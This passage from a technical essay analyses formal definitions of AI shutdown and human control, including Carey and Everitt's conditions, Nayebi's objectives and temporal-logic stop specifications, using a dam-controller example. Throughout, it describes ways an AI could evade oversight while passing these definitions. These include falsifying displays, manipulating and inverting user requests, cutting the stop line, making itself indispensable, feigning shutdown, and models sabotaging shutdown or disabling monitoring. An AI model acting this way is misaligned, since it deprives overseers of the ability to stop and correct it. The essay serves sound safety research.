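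The AI in CUT is obedient only in a weaker sense, which Carey and Everitt call obedience "on distribution", meaning that it never in fact ignores the operator pressing Stop. A policy that meets this weaker condition, along with vigilance and caution, is *weakly* shutdown instructable. The weaker condition is nearly useless for specifying control, because an AI can satisfy it by making sure that nobody ever has a reason to press Stop.

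Obedience does not depend on how one models the operator, because do(H = 0) deletes whatever function H had. A verifier can therefore check it without any psychology. But checking obedience cannot reveal manipulation, because the intervention also cuts the arrow through which the AI would influence the request. Manipulation has to be caught by the vigilance condition, which depends heavily on the operator. If the modeller avoids psychology, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, and requires vigilance for every possible operator, that includes an operator who always waits. Such an operator counts as vigilant only if stopping is never expected to be better than carrying on, so the requirement becomes that the AI never needs stopping, which few people would call a condition on human control.

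### The proof of benefit

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if E[U] ≥ 0, where zero is whatever level of utility the modeller regards as neutral. Their central result is that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. The argument is short:

1. Sort the human's possible observations into those where the actual course of events is expected to be worse than stopping, so that E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], and the rest. Call the bad group A.
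2. In A, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient AI shuts down. What happens is then the same as a forced shutdown, so E[U | x] = E[U₀ | x].
3. Outside A, E[U | x] ≥ E[U₀ | x], simply because of how the groups were sorted.
4. Average over all observations. Forcing a shutdown cannot change what the human saw beforehand, so the weights are the same on both sides and E[U] ≥ E[U₀].
5. By caution, E[U₀] ≥ 0. Therefore E[U] ≥ 0.

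(Step 2 contradicts the definition of A, so for an obedient AI and a vigilant human A must be empty. Sorting the cases is a convenient way of seeing this.)

The proof makes no assumption about the AI's intelligence or goals, which is attractive in a safety guarantee. But the guarantee is modest, since an AI that always shuts itself down immediately can satisfy it, as can a human who always presses Stop. It is also a guarantee about averages, which leaves a gap in the dam example.

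Suppose the AI runs the dam honestly most of the time, but with probability p it falsifies the display and floods the valley. The display looks normal either way, so an operator who sees it and waits has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100), or 1 − 101p, which is at least zero when p is at most 1/101. If p is one in a thousand, the expected utility is about 0.9, so an operator who waits is perfectly vigilant. Since the stop line also works and stopping does no harm, the AI is shutdown instructable, even though it deceives the operator in exactly the cases where an honest display would have led them to press Stop.

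Carey and Everitt write that a cautious AI which ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. That seems too strong, because these conditions only rule out deception so frequent or so harmful that people would do better to stop the AI on sight. They acknowledge that other manipulation is possible if the AI's good deeds outweigh it, and give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power.

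### A chatbot that inverts its orders

A system can also benefit the user in expectation while disobeying completely. Carey and Everitt show this with a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The user either dislikes the conversation (l = 0) or values it (l = 1), each with probability one half. The chatbot may manipulate the user (m = 1) or not (m = 0). The user's request is h = m XOR l, so h equals l without manipulation and the opposite of l with it. The chatbot then chooses whether to continue (o = 1) or stop (o = 0), and the result is s = o. The user's utility is u = s(2l − 1), so continuing is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who dislikes it, while stopping is worth 0.

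One policy does not manipulate the user and does what they ask (m = 0, o = h). Another manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask (m = 1, o = 1 − h).

| User | Respect and obey | Manipulate and invert |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it (l = 0) | h = 0, s = 0, u = 0 | h = 1, s = 0, u = 0 |
| Values it (l = 1) | h = 1, s = 1, u = 1 | h = 0, s = 1, u = 1 |
| Expected utility | 1/2 | 1/2 |

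The two reversals cancel, so both policies give each user exactly what they want. A chatbot that manipulates and then obeys would score −1/2. The inverting policy also satisfies vigilance and caution, because it never leaves the user worse off than a shutdown would. It fails only obedience, because under do(H = 0) it sets o to 1 and keeps talking.

Carey and Everitt call a policy like this *shutdown aligned*, meaning that the AI shuts down with probability 1 whenever E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], whatever the human asked for. A policy that is shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial by the same proof, except that step 2 follows directly from shutdown alignment. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the chatbot is a counterexample to the converse.

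A practical advantage of alignment is that nobody has to watch the AI all the time. Carey and Everitt prove that an aligned policy must also be weakly shutdown instructable if the AI is cautious, does not shut down every time, can reliably shut down when it decides to, and remains uncertain about the human's values in a suitable sense. An AI that can't tell on its own whether the human wants it to stop has to let the human say so accurately, and then act on it. This result does not apply to the inverting chatbot because it can work out l exactly from the request it has distorted.

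Whether the user of that chatbot is in control is a fair test of anyone's intuitions. They get what they want every time, and they get it because a machine has correctly guessed that they don't mean what it has made them say. Now let the user care only about being obeyed. Say that u = 1 when s = h and u = −1 otherwise. The respectful chatbot always scores 1. The inverting chatbot always scores −1, while a forced shutdown would score 0 on average, since half of the manipulated users ask for one. (These are the figures that Carey and Everitt report. The formula they print for the new utility, which sets it equal to h, does not produce them and looks like a misprint.)

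### When people change their minds

Changing the user's utility in this way is one case of a general test. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that people want corrigibility for the sake of *non-obstruction*, meaning that the AI doesn't get in their way whichever of many goals they turn out to have. In a comment on his proposal, Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to get non-obstruction.

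Carey and Everitt express both ideas mathematically using soft interventions. One replaces the function for U to represent new values, and another replaces the function for H to represent how a person with those values behaves. For instance, a user who comes to like the chatbot may also stop asking it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if E[U] ≥ E[U₀] after every change on the list, meaning that people do at least as well on average with the AI's actual behaviour as they would by forcing it to shut down.

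Only an AI that always shuts down could be non-obstructive under every imaginable change, because a change could make a person want the AI stopped but pay it no attention. Carey and Everitt therefore consider changes that *preserve vigilance*, meaning that the human remains vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes.

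One direction follows from the argument used to prove benefit. Vigilance still holds by assumption. Obedience still holds because do(H = 0) overrides the person's new behaviour, and because the person's new values affect only how they score the outcome. Steps 1 to 4 then give E[U] ≥ E[U₀] without requiring caution.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that fails and construct a person whom it harms. If the AI sometimes disobeys, this person presses Stop in exactly that situation and loses α whenever the AI ignores a request. If α is large enough, they would be better off forcing a shutdown. If vigilance sometimes fails, the person instead loses α whenever the AI carries on in a situation where they ought to have stopped it. The definition requires probability 1 because even a very rare lapse is catastrophic under some possible set of values.

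This is the paper's most valuable result for anyone writing a specification, because it explains why obedience is worth having even from an AI that already knows what people want. The inverting chatbot, for example, serves its users perfectly until their values change in a way it did not allow for.

But the restriction to vigilance-preserving changes excludes deceived people as well as inattentive ones. In the earlier example, the AI floods the valley once in a thousand rounds while the display looks normal. If the operator comes to value a flood at −10,000, waiting has an expected utility of about −9, so they should press Stop. But the display looks the same as before, so they keep waiting. They are no longer vigilant, which means the change does not preserve vigilance and the theorem doesn't cover it. The AI still counts as non-obstructive in the theorem's sense, even though its deception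 prevents the operator from acting on their new values.

### The indispensable AI

An obedient AI with a vigilant overseer can still avoid being stopped by making the stop too harmful. In the last row of the dam table, the AI has made the region depend on it and then runs the dam badly, which results in −10. The Stop button works and the operator is fully informed, but pressing it would result in −50, which is worse than −10, so a vigilant operator waits.

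Non-obstruction doesn't rule out this AI either, because E[U] = −10 is higher than E[U₀] = −50. Carey and Everitt compare the AI's behaviour with a shutdown that comes *after* its first move, when it has already done the damage. In Turner's original version, the alternative is never switching the AI on. A region that had never had the AI would not have come to depend on it, so −10 is a loss against that alternative.

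Caution rules out this AI by requiring E[U₀] ≥ 0, the only one of the three conditions it fails. Without caution, the proof of benefit would stop at step 4, having shown that −10 is no worse than −50 but not that the AI is beneficial.

Whether an AI counts as cautious depends on which condition the modeller assigns zero utility. Carey and Everitt say that treating zero as neutral loses no generality, because anyone can shift a utility function up or down, which is mathematically correct, but a shift can change whether the AI passes the test for caution. If zero is the condition of a region that never had the AI, the dependent region's AI fails. If the modeller later resets zero to the condition of a dependent region whose AI has just stopped, the same AI passes. The modeller therefore has to fix zero in advance, and preferably not let the AI's seller choose it.

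Also, U₀ includes everything the AI did before the shutdown. Suppose the AI first supplies cheap power worth 60, then makes the region dependent on it. Stopping it now leaves a total of 60 − 50 = 10, which is positive, so the AI is cautious. Letting it continue leaves 60 − 10 = 50, so the operator will never press Stop, and the AI satisfies all three conditions. Caution therefore does not exclude an AI that makes people dependent on it, as long as its earlier benefits outweigh the harm of shutting it down.

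A stricter rule would count utility only from the moment of the request. An AI that provided its benefits beforehand would then fail the test, but so would a well-made pacemaker, which nobody would accuse of usurping control even though the patient is gravely harmed if it stops. Most people's judgement probably depends on whether there was another way to meet the same need and on who removed it, and U₀ includes neither fact.

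### What the definition costs

The definitions of vigilance and caution both include the human's true utility function, U, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge is awkward. Their algorithm maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, and it returns a shutdown-instructable policy whenever one exists. But a designer who could write down U could build an AI to maximise U, and would have much less need for a way to shut the AI down. Corrigibility was originally meant to protect people when the designer has got the utility function wrong.

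Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the same complaint about work with causal influence diagrams and instead gives the AI five separate scores. In strict order of priority, these are for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact and doing its task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game such an AI always waits for the human's decision, even if the human is not fully rational. Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. To recover a guarantee of benefit, Nayebi then assumes a vigilant human and a harmless shutdown and applies Carey and Everitt's result, so the guarantee again depends on human utility through its assumptions. Nayebi also changes the caution condition by averaging the value of shutdown over starting states drawn before the AI has acted.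 This suits a single round but could not detect an AI that makes itself indispensable.

A verifier may not need the full function. For the dam, where the policies in the table involve no chance, it is enough to know whether each outcome is better or worse than a shutdown, and whether a shutdown is acceptable. When chance is involved, as with the rare deception, the verdict depends on how *much* worse a flood is. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes: AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the human, tools that detect lying, and penalties on large or irreversible effects. They expect some of these to fall short of vigilance with probability 1.

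Obedience avoids the problem of values but requires a definition of shutdown. Switching off a simple machine is enough, but switching off an AI that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and it may be useless if the AI has passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt write that the AI would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. That second requirement is hardly easier to formalise than human control itself.

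The framework also requires someone to know the causal structure. Carey notes that experts sometimes know which variables affect which but not by how much, and the diagrams suit those cases well. In other cases experts know too little, or the world branches in ways that no fixed diagram describes. The framework has only one agent in the full sense, so other companies' AI systems, or a human who reacts strategically to the AI's policy, have to be represented as fixed functions.

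In a shutdown problem, the human can only ask the AI to shut down. Carey and Everitt argue that this case is probably the key to other kinds of correction, since an AI that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction, and a long interaction can be treated as a series of shutdown problems, one for each moment. But a dam operator mostly wants to give orders like "release a little less", and an AI might obey every order to stop while ignoring every order to adjust. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) loosens the formulation in other ways. It replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request, makes the requirement relative to stated circumstances, and drops the usual ban on an AI causing its own shutdown, because an AI about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Carey and Everitt's definition already permits an AI to do this, because it allows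 a vigilant human to ask for a shutdown more often than necessary.

Every formula above assumes one fixed AI policy. If an update or an attacker changes the policy, the proof no longer applies. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited number of steps remain possible. The assumption matters even when the policy never changes. Suppose an AI cuts the stop line, but watches the button and halts itself whenever the operator presses it. Under do(H = 0) it shuts down with probability 1, so the definition counts it as obedient and cannot distinguish it from an AI that left the line alone. Yet the operator can no longer force it to stop, and it halts only because its policy is to comply. A condition that separates the two AIs has to cover every action the AI could take, including those its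 policy never selects.

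## Requiring that a stop or override always works

A specification can require the channel between the operator and the gates to work in every state the system can reach. This distinguishes an AI that leaves the stop line alone from one that cuts it but halts itself on request. A condition that must hold in every reachable state is called an invariant, and to write this one we need a notation for what could happen next.

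### Branching futures

Computation tree logic, or CTL, treats the future of a state as a tree. Every choice by the operator or the AI opens new branches, and each path through the tree is one possible history. A CTL operator has two letters. The first is A for all paths or E for at least one path. The second is X for the next state, F for some time now or later, or G for now and always. Four combinations do most of the work:

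- **EX p:** at least one possible next state satisfies p.
- **AX p:** every possible next state satisfies p.
- **EF p:** at least one path leads to a state that satisfies p.
- **AG p:** every state on every path satisfies p.

The requirement that the valley stay dry is written AG(not flooded). An arrow means "if … then", and a statement with an arrow is true wherever its "if" part is false.

### A halt that only the AI can choose

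An obvious way to require a working stop is to demand that a halt be possible next whenever the dam is running:

AG(running → EX halted)

The dam is running in NORMAL, FAULT, FALSE and CUT. In NORMAL, FAULT and FALSE, the operator can press Stop, which leads to HALTED, so EX halted is true. In CUT the button does nothing, but the AI can still halt itself, and EX requires only one branch that leads to a halted state. The condition therefore holds in all four states, even though nobody can stop the AI in CUT.

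EX does not specify who chooses the branch, so it does not distinguish the operator's power to stop the AI from the AI's power to stop itself.

### Access and effect

CTL describes states, whereas pressing the button in the six-state model is a choice made between states. We can fix this by dividing each step in two. The operator moves first and the model records the choice, and then the AI moves. Call a state *ready* if the dam is running and it is the operator's turn, and *pressed* if the operator has just chosen Stop. Two conditions replace the one that failed:

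- **Access:** AG(ready → EX pressed). The operator can always press.
- **Effect:** AG(pressed → AX halted). Pressing always works.

The access condition can safely use EX because only the operator moves in that half of the step. The effect condition uses AX, so it covers everything the AI could do in reply. In CUT, the operator can still press, but the AI can then continue, and the verifier returns that history as a counterexample.

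A game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why the effect condition is not enough by itself. An AI that learns human values has a sign error in its reward function one time in ten. Half of those times, the error leads it to an action worth −50 to the human, which is an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's average reward is negative. A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the faulty AI can weigh it against its faulty rewards. If the programmers hard-code the AI's response to the instruction, the human can order a safe action and then a shutdown, and gets 0.9 on average. Carey then adds a path that bypasses the state where the human can press the shutdown button. The faulty AI takes that path, and the loss returns. The button still works in the bypassed state, so the effect condition holds, but access fails because the AI never enters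 that state.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small verified module instead of on all of the AI's values being right. A channel condition is appealing mainly for the same reason, since the verifier needs to know what the AI can do to the channel but doesn't need to know its values.

If every AI move is left open, the dam itself fails the effect condition, because some AI could move to CUT. Engineers can respond by putting the stop line out of the AI's reach, which removes that move from the model. Every AI then passes, however capable, provided the model describes the line correctly.

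If they can't do that, the verifier has to judge a particular AI. The verifier should use the AI's policy only to determine which states the AI reaches. In each of those states, it should check whether a press would halt the dam *whatever* the AI did. If it used the policy in this second step too, the check would have the same flaw as obedience.

| What the AI does | Is a halt always possible next? | Does a press always halt this AI? | Would a press always halt the dam, whatever the AI did? |
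|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in NORMAL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moves to CUT and ignores the button | Yes | No | No |
| Moves to CUT and halts itself when the operator presses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moves to FALSE, then floods | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the right-hand column, control is lost when the stop line is dead, even though the AI runs the dam well, and most people would agree. The AI with the falsified display still passes, because its stop works until the flood. A channel condition misses this case, and only something like vigilance can catch it.

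The specification also holds after the operator has used the stop. HALTED is neither ready nor pressed, so both conditions hold there automatically. If the modeller had left out "ready" and written AG(EX pressed), using the stop would violate the specification, because there is nothing left to press in HALTED. An AI could then satisfy the specification only by making sure that nobody ever stopped it.

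### What "pressed" and "halted" must cover

Both conditions are useful only if the model has the right variables. If the model represents the stop line as a variable that no move can change, it is easy to prove that a stop takes effect, but the proof is worthless because it assumes the AI can't interfere with the line. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The model therefore has to represent the parts of a channel as variables that the AI's moves can alter. For the dam, these include the sensor, the display, the button, the line, the gate motors and their power supply.

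*Pressed* should record who pressed. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether AI agents stop when told, lets the agent check a signature on the request. Without a signature, an agent might refuse only because it doubted where the request came from. But requiring one prevents people without credentials from using the stop. In a scenario from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an AI lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child could have stopped it with a button that anyone can press, like the red one on an escalator. Authentication also adds a part that can fail, because an AI could disable the stop by revoking the operator's key, without touching the line.

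*Halted* is harder to define. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that stopping an agent may not stop the work it has started, and may trigger more. Its shutdown procedure also cancels pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access, using records that the agents cannot modify. The procedure works only on activity that the evaluator still controls. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer proposes, as a failsafe, giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and has to rule out an AI that first releases other powerful systems to make sure it gets shut down. A state must therefore count as halted only if no copies or subagents are running, so the model has to include a list of them.

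A halt should also last. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, model shutdown as a set of states that the AI cannot leave. They prove that an AI which reaches those states quickly in one model will also do so in a sufficiently similar model, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but has a way out. An arbitrarily small change to the model can create such a state. If an apparently halted AI has a one in a thousand chance of restarting at each step, it will restart after a thousand steps on average. For the dam, this adds the condition AG(halted → AX halted), with an exception if people should be able to restart it.

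Finally, halting the controller must not endanger the dam. Perez contrasts escalators, which are usually safe to stop at once, with chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can release heat, pressure or toxic gas. Machinery standards accordingly distinguish cutting the power immediately from making a controlled stop and then cutting the power. A specification for a dam controller should require it to leave the gates in a safe position when it halts, rather than freeze with them shut during a storm.

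### Time limits and failure probabilities

Real gates take time to move, so AX halted is usually too strict. AF≤3 halted requires a halt within three steps on every path. The right limit depends on how fast the harm arrives. In FAULT the AI can flood the valley in the next step, so a stop that takes three steps comes too late, even though it satisfies the formula.

Perez describes how railways deal with the same problem. No rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake at a given speed, but speed limits and spacing rules can ensure that it has enough room. Dam engineers could similarly cap the water level so that a halt always finishes before a flood can develop, which would make the water level part of the stop condition.

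Parts also break. Probabilistic CTL, or PCTL, replaces "on all paths" with a minimum probability:

AG(pressed → P≥0.999[F≤3 halted])

The condition requires every press of the button to produce a halt within three steps with probability at least 0.999. If the button, the line and the motor each work with probability 0.999, independently, the whole channel works with probability about 0.997 and fails the condition. A second line would help against accidents, because two independent lines would both fail only once in a million presses. It may not help against an AI, which can cut the second line as easily as the first. The modeller should therefore assign probabilities to wear and weather but not to the AI's moves, and should require the condition to hold for every strategy the AI could use.

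Where the probability appears in the formula also matters. Suppose the line works perfectly until it wears out, which happens with probability 0.001 each day. The formula above fails because a state with a dead line is reachable, and a press there succeeds with probability zero. The engineer could instead write P≥0.99[G≤365 live], which requires the line to last a year with probability at least 0.99. Without repairs, that probability is only 0.999^365, or about 0.69. Such a line needs inspections, and the specification has to allow time between a failure and its repair.

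### Control that lapses and returns

The 2025 international definition counted control as lost when there was "no clear path to regaining control". The obvious translation into CTL makes *control* true when the AI has halted or pressing the stop button would halt it whatever it did. Control is then lost in any state where EF(*control*) is false, meaning that no possible future leads back to control.

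This translation is much too lenient. In CUT the AI might choose to halt itself, so a path back exists and EF(control) is true. Of the six states, only FLOODED would count as a loss of control. EF also ignores the harm a recovery does, so a recovery that ruined the region would count as a clear path. A better translation would include only recoveries that people can bring about whatever the AI does, and would limit the harm those recoveries may cause.

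Suppose the dam's operator can also call a repair crew that can mend the line in one step, whatever the AI does. AG EF(control) requires that control always be recoverable, while AG(control) requires that it never lapse. An AI that cuts the line every morning but never floods the valley satisfies the recoverability condition, even if it leaves the operator powerless most of the time. The condition holds even if nobody ever calls the crew, because EF requires only that a path to control exist. For the same reason, no single history can show that the condition is false. AG AF(control) is stronger because it requires every lapse to end, and a deadline such as AF≤3 limits how long each lapse can last.

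People who excuse the broken stop line because a crew can soon repair it are requiring only that control be recoverable. That is reasonable only if recovery is faster than harm. In CUT, the AI can flood the valley in one step, so even a crew that needs only one step may be too late. The dam should therefore have to meet the condition that control never lapses. This condition forbids taking the line out of service for maintenance while the dam is running, so the engineers would have to halt the dam first or install a second line.

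### The corrigibility criteria

Soares and colleagues' 2015 work on corrigibility is the usual source of criteria for a stop requirement. Nayebi paraphrases these criteria as five demands on the AI, most of which have a counterpart in the model.

| Criterion | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Effect |
| Don't stop people from pressing it | Access |
| Don't press it yourself or cause others to | None, though the model must record who pressed |
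| Build only subagents that also shut down when told | "Halted" covers every subagent |
| Otherwise pursue the intended goal | A separate specification for the task |

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes a broader list from the same work. Under this list, the AI should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves. The tendency to repair safety measures is a form of recoverability in which the AI makes the repairs.

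These criteria mostly concern what the AI is inclined to do, while the channel conditions concern what it is able to do. An AI that could cut the line but never would may be perfectly corrigible, even though the dam fails the effect condition. If an AI wants to cut the line but can't, the dam meets the condition even though the AI is not corrigible. When nobody can verify a system's motives, it is safer to rely on the condition on ability.

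### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi tries to give the AI an incentive to preserve the channel through which humans can stop or override it. In each round the AI can propose an action and wait for approval, act without approval, or switch itself off. The AI's objective has five ranked scores, with deference to humans first, preserving the off switch second and the task last.

The switch score is close to the effect condition. Let u be 1 in states where the AI would shut down if it waited and received an "off" reply, and 0 in all other states. The score is the negative of the absolute difference between the expected value of u after the AI's move and its expected value if the AI had done nothing. Leaving the switch alone therefore gives the maximum score of zero.

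Because the penalty is the absolute difference from doing nothing, the AI is penalized as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. This conflicts with wanting an AI that repairs safety measures. In Nayebi's 2025 preprint, doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. The 2026 version allows the world to change by itself, so the AI isn't penalized for letting the switch deteriorate.

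The order of priority comes from weights. The five scores have weights α₁ to α₅, and the task reward lies between −B and B. Waiting scores 1 for deference and acting without approval scores −1, so acting without approval loses 2α₁. The most it could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. Nayebi requires α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, which makes the loss larger than the gain. With B = 10 and weights of 1 for the task, 30 for impact and 31 for truthfulness, deference needs a weight above 56. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that the gap between weights would have to be infinite. Nayebi can use finite weights because the task reward is bounded.

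Under these assumptions, Nayebi proves that in a single round an AI that maximises the total waits for approval, leaves the switch as it was, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. If the learned scores and the planning are slightly wrong, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the error. This guarantee requires a lot of work from the operator, who has to approve every movement of the gates, whereas a stop channel lets the AI work until somebody objects.

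Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds covers only an AI that values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Nayebi discounts rewards by a factor γ per round and assumes that each of three safety margins exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for impact is less than α₄, and the required order and spacing of the weights make M greater than 4.5α₄. So α₄ > 9α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 0.1. An AI that discounts the future this steeply has little reason to resist shutdown anyway, since most of the benefit of resisting comes later.

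The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. One of its factors is 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ below 0.1, this factor exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the guarantee is useful only if the error is extremely small.

Nayebi also models gradual loss of control, using a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means control is gone. If no other failure occurs, the probability that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). Since λ is at most 1, this upper bound is never lower than about 95 per cent for ten rounds. I would rely on the single-round theorem for how to rank objectives, but not on the multi-round one as evidence that a long-running AI will not interfere with its off switch.

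### How much to demand

Thorstad requires the AI to shut down on request only in stated circumstances, because he is mainly interested in arguments about existential risk. For those arguments, the AI only has to shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. In CTL, this restriction adds a condition c, giving AG((pressed and c) → AX halted). The weaker formula may suit his argument, but it is a poor specification for a dam. The verifier would have to identify the states that lead to catastrophe, which is harder than detecting a press, and an operator who wanted to stop the AI for any other reason would have no guarantee that it would halt. If an abrupt stop is dangerous in some states, it is better to require a gentler stop in those states than to require none.

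One line of research trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer lives, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad also objects that this can make agents perform worse. He describes a small game in which an agent can press a button to get three more moves and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it, while the neutral agent does so only some of the time, and designers of such games can make the resulting loss as large as they like. Channel conditions avoid this loss because they don't limit how much the AI may want a long life. But they restrict the AI in other ways, such as by keeping it away from equipment that it could usefully maintain.

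Thorstad and Perez also disagree about how far current AI systems resist being stopped. Both discuss an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models to solve a series of problems and announced a shutdown partway through. Perez stresses that some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs, and that most resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. Thorstad replies that the models had been told to finish a task, and that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in a follow-up test of three of the models. A channel condition doesn't require settling this disagreement because, as Perez notes, a model's output has effects only through the program that runs it, and people can stop that program by revoking a credential or cutting a connection.

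Orders to slow the AI, redirect it or undo what it has done each need their own access and effect conditions. These conditions are easy to write for an order like "release less water". The AI can't carry out "undo the last release" because the water has already gone downstream, so for irreversible actions like this a specification can only require the AI to get approval before it acts.

No condition on the channel can ensure that people use it. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of the unstable landing approaches they are required to abandon, although nothing prevents them from abandoning the rest. *The Veto Variable* describes the extreme case, in which an AI leaves people's veto formally intact but manages them so that they can never exercise it. Access and effect would both still hold in every state in that case.

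## Requiring that people can force an outcome, alone or together

CTL cannot express who makes a choice, so the stop condition had to split each step in two and record the operator's press as a separate state. This workaround becomes unwieldy when several operators, or a whole town, share a stop. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) instead names the people in the formula. *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (2023) distinguishes ATL, which describes who can direct a system, from CTL and related logics, which describe how the system will evolve.

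### Naming who can force what

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, defined ATL for concurrent games. A concurrent game has finite sets of players and states. In each state, all the players choose a move at the same time, and their moves together determine the next state. The dam is already a two-player concurrent game, because its transition rule δ(s, h, a) takes the operator's choice h and the AI's move a.

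The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the players in group A have strategies, one for each member, that make ψ true whatever the players outside A do. X, F and G keep their meanings from CTL, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p is true if the members of A can choose moves that make p true in the next state, whatever moves the other players make. CTL's path quantifiers are the extreme cases. "On some path" is equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ when A contains every player, and "on all paths" is equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ when A is empty.

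| State | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X halted | ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩X halted | ⟨⟨operator, AI⟩⟩X halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORMAL, FAULT, FALSE | Yes | No | Yes |
| CUT | No | Yes | Yes |
| HALTED | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FLOODED | No | No | No |

The right-hand column is EX halted, the CTL condition that failed to detect the dead stop line. No other CTL formula about halting and flooding would do better on the six-state model. From both FAULT and CUT, the dam can stay as it is, flood or halt. CTL depends only on which states can follow which, so every such formula has the same truth value in both states. ATL distinguishes them because in FAULT the operator can choose the halt, while in CUT only the AI can.

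In an example from Alur and colleagues, engineers checking the memory system of a machine called Gigamax wanted no processor to be locked out of memory for ever. Their CTL formula required only that a processor could eventually read and write if all the processors cooperated. The ATL version requires that it can do so whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues call the weaker requirement "collaborative possibility" and the stronger one "adversarial possibility". Collaborative possibility is nearly useless for specifying human control, because it lets the outcome depend on the AI's cooperation.

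A verifier can check ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted by working backwards. It starts with the set {HALTED} and adds every state from which the operator can force the next state into the set. The first round adds NORMAL, FAULT and FALSE, but not CUT, where the AI can carry on. Another round adds nothing, so the operator can force a halt from exactly the four states in the set.

The specification AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X halted also holds after the stop has been used, because a halted dam stays halted. But it doesn't require that the operator can also keep the dam running. In a railway example, Alur and colleagues say that a controller decides whether a train enters a crossing only if it can both grant and refuse the train's request. The equivalent for the dam is ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X halted together with ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X not halted. Both are true in NORMAL, FAULT and FALSE. The second is false in HALTED, so the specification,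 like the access condition, has to apply only while the dam is running.

The operator can decide whether the AI runs the dam, but cannot force the dam to keep working. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G running is false in every state, because the AI can move to FAULT, and the operator then has to halt the dam or risk a flood. A modeller who cares about outcomes can add them to the goal. If the region depends on the AI for power, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X(halted and supplied) is false even though the stop works, so this formula can detect that the AI is indispensable.

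### Strategies an operator can carry out

So far the operator has been able to choose a different move in every state. A real operator sees only the display, which looks the same in NORMAL and FALSE. Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, represent this by listing which states look alike to each player. They allow only *uniform* strategies, in which a player makes the same move in states that look alike to that player.

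Suppose the operator wants to halt the dam if it is heading for a flood and otherwise keep it running. An operator with full information can press Stop in FAULT and FALSE and wait in NORMAL. But no uniform strategy can stop in FALSE and wait in NORMAL, because the display looks normal in both. An operator who presses Stop whenever the display looks normal will shut down a healthy dam, and one who waits may let the valley flood. Always pressing Stop still guarantees a halt from both states, so a specification that requires only the ability to halt is met even when the display is falsified.

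The display in CUT, where pressing Stop does nothing, may also look normal, so an operator who sees a normal display cannot rule out CUT. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) describes the usual rule, that a strategy must succeed from every state that at least one member of the group considers possible. Under this rule, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X halted is false even in NORMAL, where the button works. This is reasonable, though it seems harsh, if "can stop the AI" means that the operator can count on stopping it. A lamp that shows whether the line is live, and that the AI cannot fake, would make the condition true again in NORMAL and FALSE.

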